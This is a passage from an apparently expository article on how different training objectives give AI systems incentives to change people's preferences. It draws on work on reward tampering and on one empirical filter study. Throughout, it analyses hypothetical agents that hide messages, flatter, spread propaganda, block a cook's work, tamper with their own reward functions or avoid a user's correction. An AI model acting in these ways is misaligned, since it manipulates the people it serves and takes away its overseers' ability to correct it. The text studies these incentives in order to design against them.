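Here $g$ is the change in the game score, $x$ is 1 when the human delivers an onion and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is 1 when the human delivers a plate and 0 otherwise. People in this model come to like whatever they do. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

Suppose the human starts at θ = 0, caring only about plates. They wander to the far corner of the kitchen, find nothing of interest, and turn back. On the way, they notice they could help the team's score by picking up an onion and dropping it in a pot, with almost no effort. If they do, θ rises to ½. Doing the onion work for a soup would now bring them 1.5 points of enjoyment, compared with 0.5 for delivering it, so they would want to move to the onion side and leave the plates to the robot.

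The robot still scores the game with θ fixed at 0, so a person who handles onions contributes no enjoyment, while one who delivers plates contributes 1 point per soup. According to Carroll and colleagues, the robot would therefore try to prevent that first onion by blocking the pot or the onions. Unlike Derek's assistant, it has a direct reason to control what the person wants, because what they want determines which job they do next.

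The team loses 25 points for a lost soup and gains only 1 point of enjoyment from a plate delivery, so if blocking the cook means losing one soup, it is worthwhile only when it protects more than 25 deliveries. If the robot can carry the onion itself, however, blocking loses almost no points. Carroll and colleagues reasoned through this example and report no trained robot that behaves this way. The example adds to Bob's case by showing how ordinary lock-in could look. The robot uses no propaganda and only stands in front of a pot, so the cook never learns that they might have liked onions.

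### Training practices that resemble this objective

Few developers would say they have chosen the initial-preference objective, but a common training method called reward modeling can amount to choosing it. The developer collects people's judgments, uses them to train a reward model that predicts how people would score an outcome, and then trains the AI system to get high scores from that model. If the developer builds the reward model once, from judgments that a user gives before the system has had a chance to affect them, the reward model is an estimate of $R_{\theta_0}$. Training the system to maximize that model's scores over long interactions then comes close to the initial-preference objective.

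Carroll and colleagues are careful about how much this likeness assumes:

- The user's preferences must not change much while they give their judgments. This is plausible if a language model interviews the user about what they want before it starts work.
- The information available to the system must reveal the user's cognitive state, at least where it matters for the score.
- If the judgments come from many people, those in the same cognitive state must evaluate things alike and change in the same ways.
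- The training must cover the range of people and situations that the system will meet.

Real projects rarely satisfy all of these conditions. A reward model built from thousands of people's judgments, made in many moods, may match nobody's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare it to a privileged objective whose evaluator is an arbitrary mixture of selves, and they see no reason to expect that mixture to strike the right balance between them. The reward model is still a fixed standard, so optimizing it can keep people's preferences from changing or push them to change, just as optimizing $R_{\theta_0}$ can. The length of the interaction also matters. A chatbot trained to score well on one response at a time has little incentive to influence what the user will think next month.

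In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer infers a reward function that would explain a person's demonstrations, then trains a system to maximize it. The result also resembles the initial-preference objective if giving the demonstrations doesn't change the person. That assumption seems safe for someone who shows a robot how to load a dishwasher, but less safe for someone who is learning to paint as they demonstrate.

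A related method infers people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. It requires a further simplification, because the contents of a house can reflect preferences from different years, as when the owner of a piano gave up playing long ago.

### When people want their earlier selves obeyed

People sometimes ask to be held to their initial preferences, even though this can seem unfair to their later selves. Alice did so when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests, and an assistant that gave way at the first one would be useless to her. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz described how people who expect to abandon their plans use commitment devices to hold themselves to them. The economist Thomas Schelling later wrote about the rules people set for themselves, which they often need someone else to enforce. Carroll and colleagues see an AI assistant in a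 similar role, with the advantage that it can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided the person can't switch it off.

That proviso matters because if relaxed Alice can switch the assistant off, she can end the commitment whenever she loses patience. If she can't, she has to live with a machine she no longer wants. The objective also gives the assistant a reason to keep her away from the switch, since worried Alice would give low scores to the burgers she would eat after switching it off. And as Carroll and colleagues note, the economists' cases are mostly ones where everybody agrees on the right course, such as giving up smoking. Cases are harder when the later self has good reasons to disagree.

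We can sort these cases using Parfit's observation that some desires are implicitly conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the Moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. Other desires are unconditional. Someone who meets a stranger on a train and comes to hope that her ambitions succeed wants her to succeed whether or not the hope lasts. Alice's instruction expresses an unconditional desire, because she gave it expecting to want something else later. The initial-preference objective treats every desire as unconditional, so my swimming at moonrise would score well even if I were cold and no longer wanted to.

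Derek wants to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, so he accepted his later misery in advance. On one theory that Parfit discusses, a life goes better when the person's desires about their own life are fulfilled, whether or not this feels good. Someone who holds that view may think the assistant did well by Derek. But Derek agreed to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, not even if he stopped wanting to be one.

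An unconditional desire may not give a person reasons to act forever either. Parfit imagines that for fifty years his two strongest desires have been that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If his desires counted equally no matter when he had them, it could be irrational for him to stop paying into the Venice fund, although he has no wish to contribute and never will again. Parfit expects this conclusion to embarrass those whose theory implies it. He finds it plausible that someone who loses a desire because they changed their mind about what is worth wanting can rationally ignore it, except in the minority of cases where we regard the change as a corruption.

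That exception covers what people fear from an influential AI system, and the initial-preference objective protects against it by treating every change of mind as if it fell under the exception. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a less drastic proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, under which people choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. The initial-preference objective is the extreme case that puts all the weight on the initial values. Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's approach is promising, but point out that somebody has to set the weights, and that a person who resets them at each decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

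A designer can honor Alice's request without going to that extreme. Alice asked the assistant to hold her to one decision about food, and it could do that without also judging her friendships, work and evenings by what she wanted on the day she installed it.

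## Planning with the reward function in force now

The initial-preference objective keeps one reward function for good, whatever happens to the person afterwards. Current-reward-function optimization keeps one only until the next step, when the system plans afresh. For a plan made at step k, a single subscript differs from moment-by-moment scoring:

$$\sum_{t=k}^{k+H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \sum_{t=k}^{k+H-1} R_{\theta_k}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

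Computer scientists developed this idea for programs that can edit themselves. Its guarantees depend on facts about programs, and some of those facts don't hold for people.

### From self-rewriting programs to reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues think that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward tampering. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that defines its goal. Before each rewrite, the program must prove that switching to the new code gives more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching for something better. It makes this comparison with its current utility function, so it adopts a new utility function only if the current one rates the switch higher.

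This rule protects the goal but not the signals the goal depends on. In Schmidhuber's standard case, utility is the expected sum of reward signals from outside. He accepts that in some environments the machine would do best by triggering a pleasure center forever and deleting most of its other software.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves a related result: an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain, judged by its present utility function, will not choose to change that function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent that differ in how they forecast and score their own future.

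| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy the forecast assumes | Incentive to modify itself | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one in force later | Present or future | Positive | It ends up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | None either way | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The present one | Future, including any changes | Negative | It resists correction |

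Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug. If it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, the change guarantees the maximum possible total of 10 without any more chess. The realistic agent does not use the bug, because a future self with the new utility function would stop trying to win, which is worse according to its current utility function. The ignorant agent predicts the future as if it would keep playing the same way after the change, so its forecast is the same either way and it might or might not use the bug.

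Everitt and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the realistic agent. They measured performance by each agent's initial utility function, assuming that it captured what the designers wanted. If it didn't, the realistic agent would resist the designers' attempts to fix it, a problem that Everitt and colleagues left open. Their later paper on reward tampering instead allows the initial reward function to be wrong and the user to correct it, which reverses the conclusion about which design behaves best.

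### Time-inconsistency

A system that switches reward functions between steps can undo its own earlier work. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that spends several steps moving rocks into a goal area, then removes them to make room for diamonds because its reward function has changed. They call such behavior time-inconsistent because the agent no longer follows the plan that was best at the previous step.

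Strotz described how people use commitment devices against time inconsistency. He also distinguished two kinds of decision maker who take the problem seriously, according to *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (2021). A pre-committer makes one plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent can't or won't commit, so it looks for a plan that it will still want to follow later, given how its future selves are likely to disobey.

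An assistant with the initial-preference objective commits to the person's initial preferences and keeps pursuing them even if the person's preferences change. An assistant that optimizes the current reward function cannot commit in this way, because the function it uses to evaluate plans changes whenever the person's preferences do. Its designer can still choose whether it should take into account, when planning, that it may not follow its current plan later.

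### Anticipating the change or ignoring it

Everitt and colleagues call a system TI-considering if it takes time-inconsistency into account when planning. Such a system is the same as the realistic agent of 2016. It scores the future with its present reward function but predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. It plans backwards from the last step, where it finds the best action for every state and every reward function it might have at that point. It then moves back one step at a time, treating the later choices as given.

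A TI-ignoring system plans as if it will choose all later actions itself, using its present reward function. Its algorithm is simpler because it doesn't need to predict future reward functions or work backwards. When the reward function changes, its forecasts are wrong and it replans. It closely resembles the ignorant agent.

Alice's three evenings show how far apart the two designs can be. Worried Alice scores a salad at 2 and a burger at −4, and once relaxed she would prefer burgers. The assistant is about to serve salad on the first evening. A friend wants to visit afterwards, and her visit would leave Alice relaxed from the second evening on. The assistant can pass on the friend's message or lose it. Worried Alice scores every plan made on the first evening:

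| Design | Forecast if the friend visits | Forecast if she stays away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TI-considering | 2 − 4 − 4 = −6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| TI-ignoring | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

The TI-considering assistant predicts that it will serve burgers to a relaxed Alice, which is very bad by worried Alice's standards, so it would give up to 12 points to keep the friend away. The TI-ignoring assistant expects to serve salad whether or not the friend visits, so it has no reason to lose the message. If the friend visits, it replans and serves burgers on the second and third evenings.

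An assistant with the initial-preference objective would have no reason to lose the message either, as long as Alice eats what it serves, because it would keep serving salad whatever she came to want. The TI-considering design is therefore the most protective of the three. Its future behavior depends on Alice's preferences, so it has an extra reason to keep them from changing.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes the same protective incentive in a simulated agent. The agent avoids actions that would create a successor with a different reward function if the difference would change the successor's behavior. It also has an incentive to intervene when a physical process could otherwise corrupt its reward function. Alice's friend is such a process from the assistant's point of view.

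Developers may get one of these designs without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values an action by what the system actually does next, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which values an action by the best thing the system could do next, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test the designs by reasoning through a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to collect diamonds. Two numbers, each either +1 or −1, make up the agent's reward function:

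$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The rewards start out reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. One square of the grid represents the user, who sets the rewards to their intended values, −1 for rocks and +1 for diamonds, when the agent crosses it. Two other squares represent the reward function, and stepping on one flips the sign of the corresponding reward. The designers assume that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the squares that flip the signs, but nothing in the grid prevents it from doing either.

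To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that one rock and one diamond are within reach.

| Design | What the agent does | Reward it receives per step | Reward by the intended function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Sets both numbers to +1, then collects both objects | 1 + 1 = 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the flipping squares, then collects the rock | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | Crosses the user's square, then collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

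The standard agent maximizes whatever reward it receives, so it gains by rewriting its reward function. The TI-considering agent never does this, because a future self that valued diamonds would fill the goal area with them, and its current reward function scores each diamond at −1. It avoids the user for the same reason. It does worst of the three agents at the intended task because the reward function it protects is wrong.

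The TI-ignoring agent sets off to collect rocks. Its direct route crosses the user's square, and a detour would gain it nothing because it plans as if it will keep collecting rocks either way. Once the user corrects the numbers, it replans and collects the diamond.

This success depends partly on the layout of the grid. A wall stands beside the agent's starting square, and the user stands on the obvious way out. If the user stood in a far corner, the TI-ignoring agent would have no reason to go there for a correction, whereas an agent designed to learn the user's fixed, unknown wishes would go. The TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to avoid a flipping square on its route, so it can damage itself by accident, a flaw that counted against the ignorant agent in 2016.

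Everitt and colleagues therefore leave open which of the two designs is better. The choice depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

### Three claims and what they assume

They make three claims. Claim 1 is that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. Claim 2 is that the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. More exactly, the goal is for the agent's later actions to also be best under the current function, so edits that don't interfere with this are acceptable. Claim 3 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function.

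Claims 2 and 3 hold only under certain assumptions about the reward function:

- Private: the reward function has no direct effect on the outside world. It matters only through the agent's own actions.
- Uninformative: knowing the reward function doesn't help to predict what the world will do next.
- State-based: a reward function scores states of the world, and doesn't score which reward function is in force.

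Claim 2 needs all three assumptions, but Claim 3 needs only privacy and state-based reward. This is because the TI-ignoring agent plans as if its later selves would never look at the new reward function, so they couldn't learn from it.

The assumptions can fail even for machines. If other agents can inspect a system's reward function, the system may have an incentive to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. If a user's reaction to tampering would reveal something useful about the world, a TI-considering agent may tamper to see the reaction. Everitt and colleagues say that such failures would be easy to miss without a causal diagram, in which each assumption appears as a missing arrow.

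### A first experimental test

For years, only proofs and hand-worked examples supported these designs. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) observe in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* that none of the earlier work had evaluated the idea in practice, and they built a version that runs on top of standard learning algorithms.

These algorithms learn from a store of past experiences, each recording a state, an action, the reward and the state that followed. The new method treats every experience as a possible change to the agent's values. When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience in the store and one without. It then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the agent's current estimate of reward, frozen for the comparison.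 If learning from the experience would lower the score, the method discards the experience and restarts the episode. The method is close to the TI-considering design because it forecasts how a change will alter later behavior and judges the result by the agent's current standards.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robot-control tasks, with ten runs of each. One gridworld was a variant of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Agents without the filter exploited such flaws, while filtered agents ended up performing comparably to an agent trained on the true reward, which they never saw. In the robot tasks, agents that stopped learning after their initial training did substantially worse, so the filter wasn't succeeding just by blocking everything.

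They also proved that if the agent's estimate of the true return is never off by more than ε, the filter rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and accepts any that would raise it by more than 2ε. In practice, the initial data must contain no hacking, or the agent can't distinguish progress from exploitation. The researchers collected the initial data for the gridworlds in safe versions with the exploit removed.

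The results are good evidence that judging changes by present standards can stop tampering when those standards are sound. They don't show which of the two designs is better, because every task gave the agent initial data that pointed to the right goal. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, where the agent starts with the wrong reward function, the user's correction would look just like a hack to the agent.

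An assistant that plans with its current reward function can also discard a rating that reflects a real change of mind. Suppose it has learned that Alice scores a burger at −4, and one evening she gives it a 6. Because the rating conflicts with its reward model, the assistant trains two copies of itself, one with the rating and one without. If the copy that learns from the rating serves more burgers, the old reward model scores that copy lower, and the assistant discards the rating. It would do this whether a friend or a clever advertisement had persuaded her.

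### People act on their preferences

Privacy is the first assumption to fail for people. A reward function inside a computer can sit in memory without affecting anything else, but Alice's preferences determine what she buys, whom she calls and whether she opens the app. An assistant can therefore still gain by changing them, as it can under the initial-preference objective. Replanning doesn't prevent this, because the gain arises within a single plan.

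In Carroll and colleagues' example, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. A TI-ignoring assistant makes him anxious enough to aim for three units instead of two, although Claim 3 would rule this out if his preferences were private. The assistant then replans by his new standards. Carroll and colleagues list the best policy for each of his possible reward functions, and once he aims for three, the best policy by his standards is to make him aim for four. They write that replanning leaves this example unchanged, but by their own list it adds a second push, from three to four. The escalation stops at four only because the model includes no higher target.

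The cook in the *Overcooked* example fares a little better. As long as the cook cares only about plates, the robot still has a reason to block the first onion. If the cook gets an onion into the pot anyway, the robot replans with the cook's new preferences, which favor onion work, and then has a reason to help with the switch. A robot with the initial-preference objective would go on resisting.

Preferences are also informative, since what Alice wants is one of the best predictors of what she will do. This undermines Claim 2, because a TI-considering assistant could have reasons other than preservation to influence her. For example, it might unsettle her in order to see how she reacts.

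The assumption of state-based reward holds in Carroll and colleagues' model only because the model can't represent people's views about what they might come to want. Real people have such views. If Alice would hate to become someone who doesn't care about her health, and a richer reward function recorded this, an assistant of either design would have a direct reason to keep her as she is. Doing so would be influence in the technical sense, but it would serve a wish she actually has.

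This approach is also difficult in practice, because nobody can query Alice about any imagined future the way a program can evaluate its reward function on one. The assistant has to estimate her "current reward function" from her past clicks and remarks, and if that estimate lags by a month, it will plan for the preferences she had a month ago.

Without an intended reward function for Alice, there is no standard for judging whether a change in her preferences is a correction or tampering. A TI-ignoring assistant adopts her new preferences whether they came from a friend's argument or from the assistant's own soothing words.

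Both designs still remove the incentive to change people's preferences to get higher scores, because a person's new preferences aren't used to score any part of the plan that produced them. A system of either design can have other reasons to change people. The TI-ignoring design also still tolerates correction to some extent. It may resist a change in preferences that would alter how the person acts, but it doesn't resist one merely because its own later plans would change to match.

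### Replanning for Bob and Derek

Carroll and colleagues approach the same design from the initial-preference objective. They point out that a horizon of H steps can mean either the length of an episode, where the system makes one plan and carries it out to the end, or the depth of planning, where the system looks H steps ahead, acts once, and repeats.

Whether a system plans once or replans at every step matters even when preferences never change. In one example, a system can stay put for a steady reward or leave for a larger reward that it can collect only once. If it makes a single plan for several steps, it stays until the last step and then leaves. If it replans at every step and looks at least two steps ahead, it stays forever, because each new plan puts off leaving until its last step.

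If a system with the initial-preference objective replans in this way, each new plan treats the person's present state as the initial one and scores all of the next H steps by their present preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this essentially identical to TI-ignoring current-reward-function optimization. An earlier paper by Everitt and colleagues described that method as scoring simulated futures with the "current or initial" reward function, though the two differ once the person's preferences change. With H = 1, the method becomes the myopic objective.

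Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies under both readings. Besides Bob, Diana and Derek, their examples include a reader who enjoys clickbait at first but later becomes disillusioned with it.

| Person | One plan, scored by the first day's preferences | A new plan at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob | Always expose him to conspiracy theories if he starts out influenced, never if he starts out natural | Expose him whenever he is influenced, leave him alone whenever he is natural |
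| Diana | Always nudge her to work out if she starts out energized, never if she starts out tired | Nudge her whenever she is energized, leave her alone whenever she is tired |
| Derek | Always encourage him to write poetry | Encourage him while he is ambitious, stop once he is unhappy |
| The reader | Always serve clickbait | Serve clickbait until it disillusions them, then ordinary news |

Bob gains little from replanning. If he starts out influenced, the first plan keeps him influenced, and the system then evaluates the next plan by those same influenced preferences. The result is again reward lock-in, even though the system isn't tied to any fixed set of his preferences.

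The improvement comes when exposure fails. With the earlier failure rate of 1 in 100, if developers retrain a system with the initial-preference objective once a month, it takes an average of 100 months to release him. A TI-ignoring system that replans every day releases him after the first failure, which takes an average of 100 days.

A TI-considering system follows the same policy for Bob in this small model, but it has a strong reason to prevent failures. It predicts that plans based on natural Bob's preferences would leave him alone, and influenced Bob scores each step without exposure at −100 instead of 100. A failure with 30 steps left therefore loses 30 × 200 = 6,000 points, so the system would sacrifice a great deal to make its propaganda more reliable. The TI-ignoring system expects to lose nothing from the same failure, because it expects to keep exposing him regardless.

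Derek gains much more from replanning. Under a single plan, the assistant pushes him towards poetry for all ten steps. With replanning, it pushes once, finds him unhappy, and stops. Ambitious Derek scores an encouraged step at 10, as before. If unhappy Derek scores a step at 0 when the assistant leaves him alone, the scores he gives at each step add up to 10, compared with −80 under the single plan.

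But the assistant still makes the first push, because it expects to give ten steps of encouragement worth 100 points, when in fact it gives only one. If giving up poetry later revived his old ambition, the assistant would push him again based on the same false forecast, because its objective gives no weight to how he felt about poetry last time.

A TI-considering assistant would correctly predict Derek's change of heart. A push now would earn it 10 points, and its later self would then stop. Since 10 is more than 0, it would push. Now suppose it could also flatter him about his poems so that he never stopped wanting to write them. Ambitious Derek would then score all ten steps at 10 each, so the flattery would be worth 90 points to the assistant. The TI-ignoring assistant would predict no gain from flattery, since it already expects 100 points. Flattered Derek would also have the highest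 total by his own scores at each step, because the assistant had kept him wanting what it was giving him.

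## Scoring each moment by the preferences held then, and choosing how far ahead to plan

Adding up the scores that Derek gives at each step, flattered or not, is an objective in its own right. Under the moment-by-moment objective, the system looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H) \,\big]$$

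This objective scores Tuesday's dinner by the preferences Alice has on Tuesday, not those she had on Sunday. Carroll and colleagues say the appeal is that Alice should judge each moment by her preferences at the time, because that is when she experiences it.

Scoring each moment by the preferences held then has an advantage over scoring everything by initial preferences. Once Derek comes to hate writing poetry, his low scores count against any further encouragement. With the reward values that Carroll and colleagues give him, the best policy is to leave him alone. This method also avoids the scare campaign for the man who drinks too little water, because his anxiety would lower his later scores.

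Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, fares worse. He starts out with his natural preferences, so the objective uses those to score the first exposure, then uses his influenced preferences to score all the later ones.

| Steps planned | Never influence | Always influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 200 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | −100 + 900 = 800 |

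The first exposure loses 110 points, because natural Bob gives it −100 where he would have given inaction 10. Each later exposure gains 90, because influenced Bob gives 100 where natural Bob would have given 10. One gain of 90 doesn't make up for that loss, but two do, so influence is best when planning three or more steps ahead.

Natural Bob could prevent the influence by giving the first exposure a low enough score, and a defender of the objective could argue that he would do so if he really minded. But the score would have to be below −800 to prevent influence over ten steps, and below −8,900 over a hundred, so Bob would have to know the horizon and exaggerate to match. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. If natural Bob may adjust his scores to get his way, influenced Bob may too, and each would keep exaggerating further to override the other, without end.

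The kitchen robot has a less sinister form of the same incentive. The initial-preference objective gave it a reason to keep a cook who likes plates away from the onions, but the moment-by-moment objective gives it a reason to block the plates until the cook gives in and starts carrying onions. A soup takes three onions and one plate, so a cook who has come to love onion work can get up to 3 points of enjoyment per soup, compared with 1 for a cook who loves plates. If blocking the plates means the team makes one fewer soup, the robot makes up the loss after about 13 more soups.

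### When both selves prefer inaction

In Bob's case the two selves disagree, so any objective must go against one of them. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the selves agree and the moment-by-moment objective goes against both. The system can do nothing, which puts the person in their original state at the next step, or influence them, which puts them in a changed state. The original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the changed self scores them at 25 and 20, so each prefers inaction by 5 points at every step.

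Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who scores the steps | Never influence | Influence twice, then do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original self throughout | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 |
| The changed self throughout | 25 + 25 + 25 = 75 | 20 + 20 + 25 = 65 |
| Whoever is present at each step | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 |

The system influences the person at every step except the last, because doing so lowers the current step's score by 5 points and raises the next step's by 20.

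Those 20 points come entirely from the changed self's habit of giving higher scores. Subtracting 20 from both of that self's scores makes them 5 and 0, the same as the original self's. This doesn't change either self's preferences between policies, but influence no longer gives the higher score. In this example, it does so only if the changed self adds more than 5 points to every score. A person's choices between two options can show how far apart they rate them, but not whether the scores are 5 and 0 or 25 and 20.

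If the numbers measured happiness, there might be a case for moving the person to the state where everything feels better. Carroll and colleagues consider this but think the system should respect the person's autonomy when all the person's reward functions agree. That seems right when a learning method has inferred the numbers from preferences. The objective assumes that the scores of different selves are on one scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

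### Why longer horizons favor influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that the pattern in Bob's table is fairly general. Their Theorem 1 covers finite models in which nothing happens by chance and the person has just two cognitive states, θ<sub>0</sub> at the start and θ<sub>Δ</sub> after a change. The change is permanent and happens only if the system takes an influence action in a particular outside state, which the system can reach.

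The theorem compares long-run averages. For a policy π that starts from outside state s and cognitive state θ, the average score per step is

$$\bar{r}(\pi, s, \theta) = \lim_{h \to \infty} \frac{1}{h} \sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Let $\Pi_0$ be the set of policies that never change the person, and let $s'_\Delta$ be the outside state just after the influence action. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

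$$\bar{r}(\pi, s'_\Delta, \theta_\Delta) - \max_{\pi_0 \in \Pi_0} \bar{r}(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_0) > \varepsilon$$

If the system can earn a higher average score from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, the moment-by-moment objective creates an influence incentive once the planning horizon is long enough, meaning that every best policy changes the person.

The proof builds a policy that goes to the right state as quickly as possible, takes the influence action, and then follows π. The steps before the change may score very badly, but their number is fixed, so their effect on the average goes to zero as the number of steps grows. This policy's average therefore exceeds that of any policy in $\Pi_0$ by more than ε. Because the model is finite, there is a single threshold for h beyond which the policy's total over h steps exceeds that of every policy in $\Pi_0$ by more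 than εh.

The theorem applies to Alice if soothing relaxes her permanently and nothing else does. Worried Alice gives the first burger −4 and would have given a salad 2, so soothing her loses 6 points on the first evening. Relaxed Alice gives burgers 6, so each later evening gains 4 points over the salad worried Alice would have had. Soothing therefore scores higher overall if the horizon is at least three evenings. If worried Alice gave the first burger −1,000, soothing would still score higher from a horizon of 252 evenings, a little over eight months. However strongly worried Alice objects, overriding her scores higher over a long enough horizon, provided her score for the first burger is finite.

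This depends on giving distant steps full weight. If the system discounted each later evening by a factor of 0.9, all the future gains would total 36 points, which could never justify a loss of 1,002.

### Recommender systems trained on engagement

The moment-by-moment objective matters in practice because developers who train recommenders by reinforcement learning come close to using it. They usually set the reward for each step to the user's engagement at that step, such as a click. Users click according to their state of mind at the time, so each click reflects R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>. Carroll and colleagues argue that maximizing total engagement amounts to maximizing the sum of moment-by-moment scores, whether developers train the system on logs of past behavior or on simulated users modeled on such logs.

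They acknowledge that the match involves some simplification. The match also treats a click as a favorable evaluation, although people click on many things they think badly of.

Engagement data also don't record what Monday's user thinks of the feed they will see on Friday, so even a developer who wanted to use initial preferences couldn't recover them from later clicks. Clicks do put all of a user's selves on a common scale, but that scale measures only how much each self clicks. Someone who has become a compulsive user and clicks on nearly everything looks like the changed self in the last example, whose scores were higher for every action.

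A chatbot developer could end up with the same objective by collecting a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply and training the system to maximize the total over whole conversations. As of 2024, Carroll and colleagues did not know of this being common practice.

Most recommenders in use at that time looked only one step ahead. Whether that makes them safer depends on how the horizon affects influence.

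### What changes with the horizon

Researchers had given conflicting advice on how far ahead a system should plan. Some recommended short horizons to keep systems from influencing people, while others gave examples of systems that plan only one step ahead and still have an incentive to influence people. A 2019 YouTube case study suggested that a longer horizon could remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

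A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty steps to talk someone into a new worldview, a system trained with a five-step horizon can't learn to do it. A short horizon also rules out good influence that takes many steps, such as teaching someone a difficult idea.

The horizon also determines whether the benefits of influence that is already possible outweigh its drawbacks. The system can expose Bob in one step, but with a two-step horizon it has no reason to.

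The remaining effect favors long horizons, because some influence pays at once and does its damage later. The clickbait example shows this. To give it concrete numbers, suppose that one piece of clickbait leaves a reader permanently disillusioned with the recommendations:

| What the system serves | Score from a trusting reader | Score from a disillusioned reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary news | 3 | 1 |
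| Clickbait | 5 | 0 |

A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait, because 5 is more than 3. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and serving only news earns 9. The best plan is news, news, clickbait, which earns 11. The system still exploits the reader's trust in the last step, because the plan doesn't count the lower rewards that would follow once the reader is disillusioned.

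If the system makes a new plan at every step and looks at least two steps ahead, it never reaches the last step of its plan, so it serves news forever. A system that looks only one step ahead serves clickbait immediately, then serves news to a disillusioned reader from then on. Over ten steps it collects 14 points, compared with 30 for a system that serves only news.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. But they warn that the same change could let a system discover how to create addictive habits, which takes longer than getting a click. In 2024 they considered it an open question whether real recommenders discover such long-term strategies.

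### Best at six steps, not at sixteen

Carroll and colleagues show that a kind of influence may not have a single threshold that designers can stay on the safe side of. In one of their examples, the system commits at the start to either inaction or influence. Inaction earns 1 point at every step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, while the person is still unchanged. The changed person then gives it 9 points, and one point less at each later step.

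| Horizon | Total for inaction | Total for influence | Better plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | −20 | Inaction |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | Inaction |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | Influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 | 16 | 15 | Inaction |

For horizons longer than two, the total for influence is −½H² + 11½H − 41, which exceeds H only when H is from 6 to 15. With a horizon of one step, the system can't change the person. A designer who tested this system at horizons of 3 and 20 would find no incentive to influence the person at either, and might wrongly conclude that a horizon of 10 was safe.

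The best plan can even alternate forever as the horizon grows. Suppose influence earns 1 at every step, while inaction earns ½ at the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is best at every odd horizon and inaction at every even one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that real systems alternate like this. A rise and fall like the one in the table seems much more plausible, for instance with a fad that takes some effort to start and then wears off.

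### Training for one step at a time

The shortest possible horizon gives the myopic objective. At each step, the system maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

and gives no weight to anything later. It never turns natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the first exposure scores −100. But if he is already influenced, it keeps exposing him, because each exposure scores 100. So the myopic objective prevents the system from investing in a change of preferences, but not from maintaining one.

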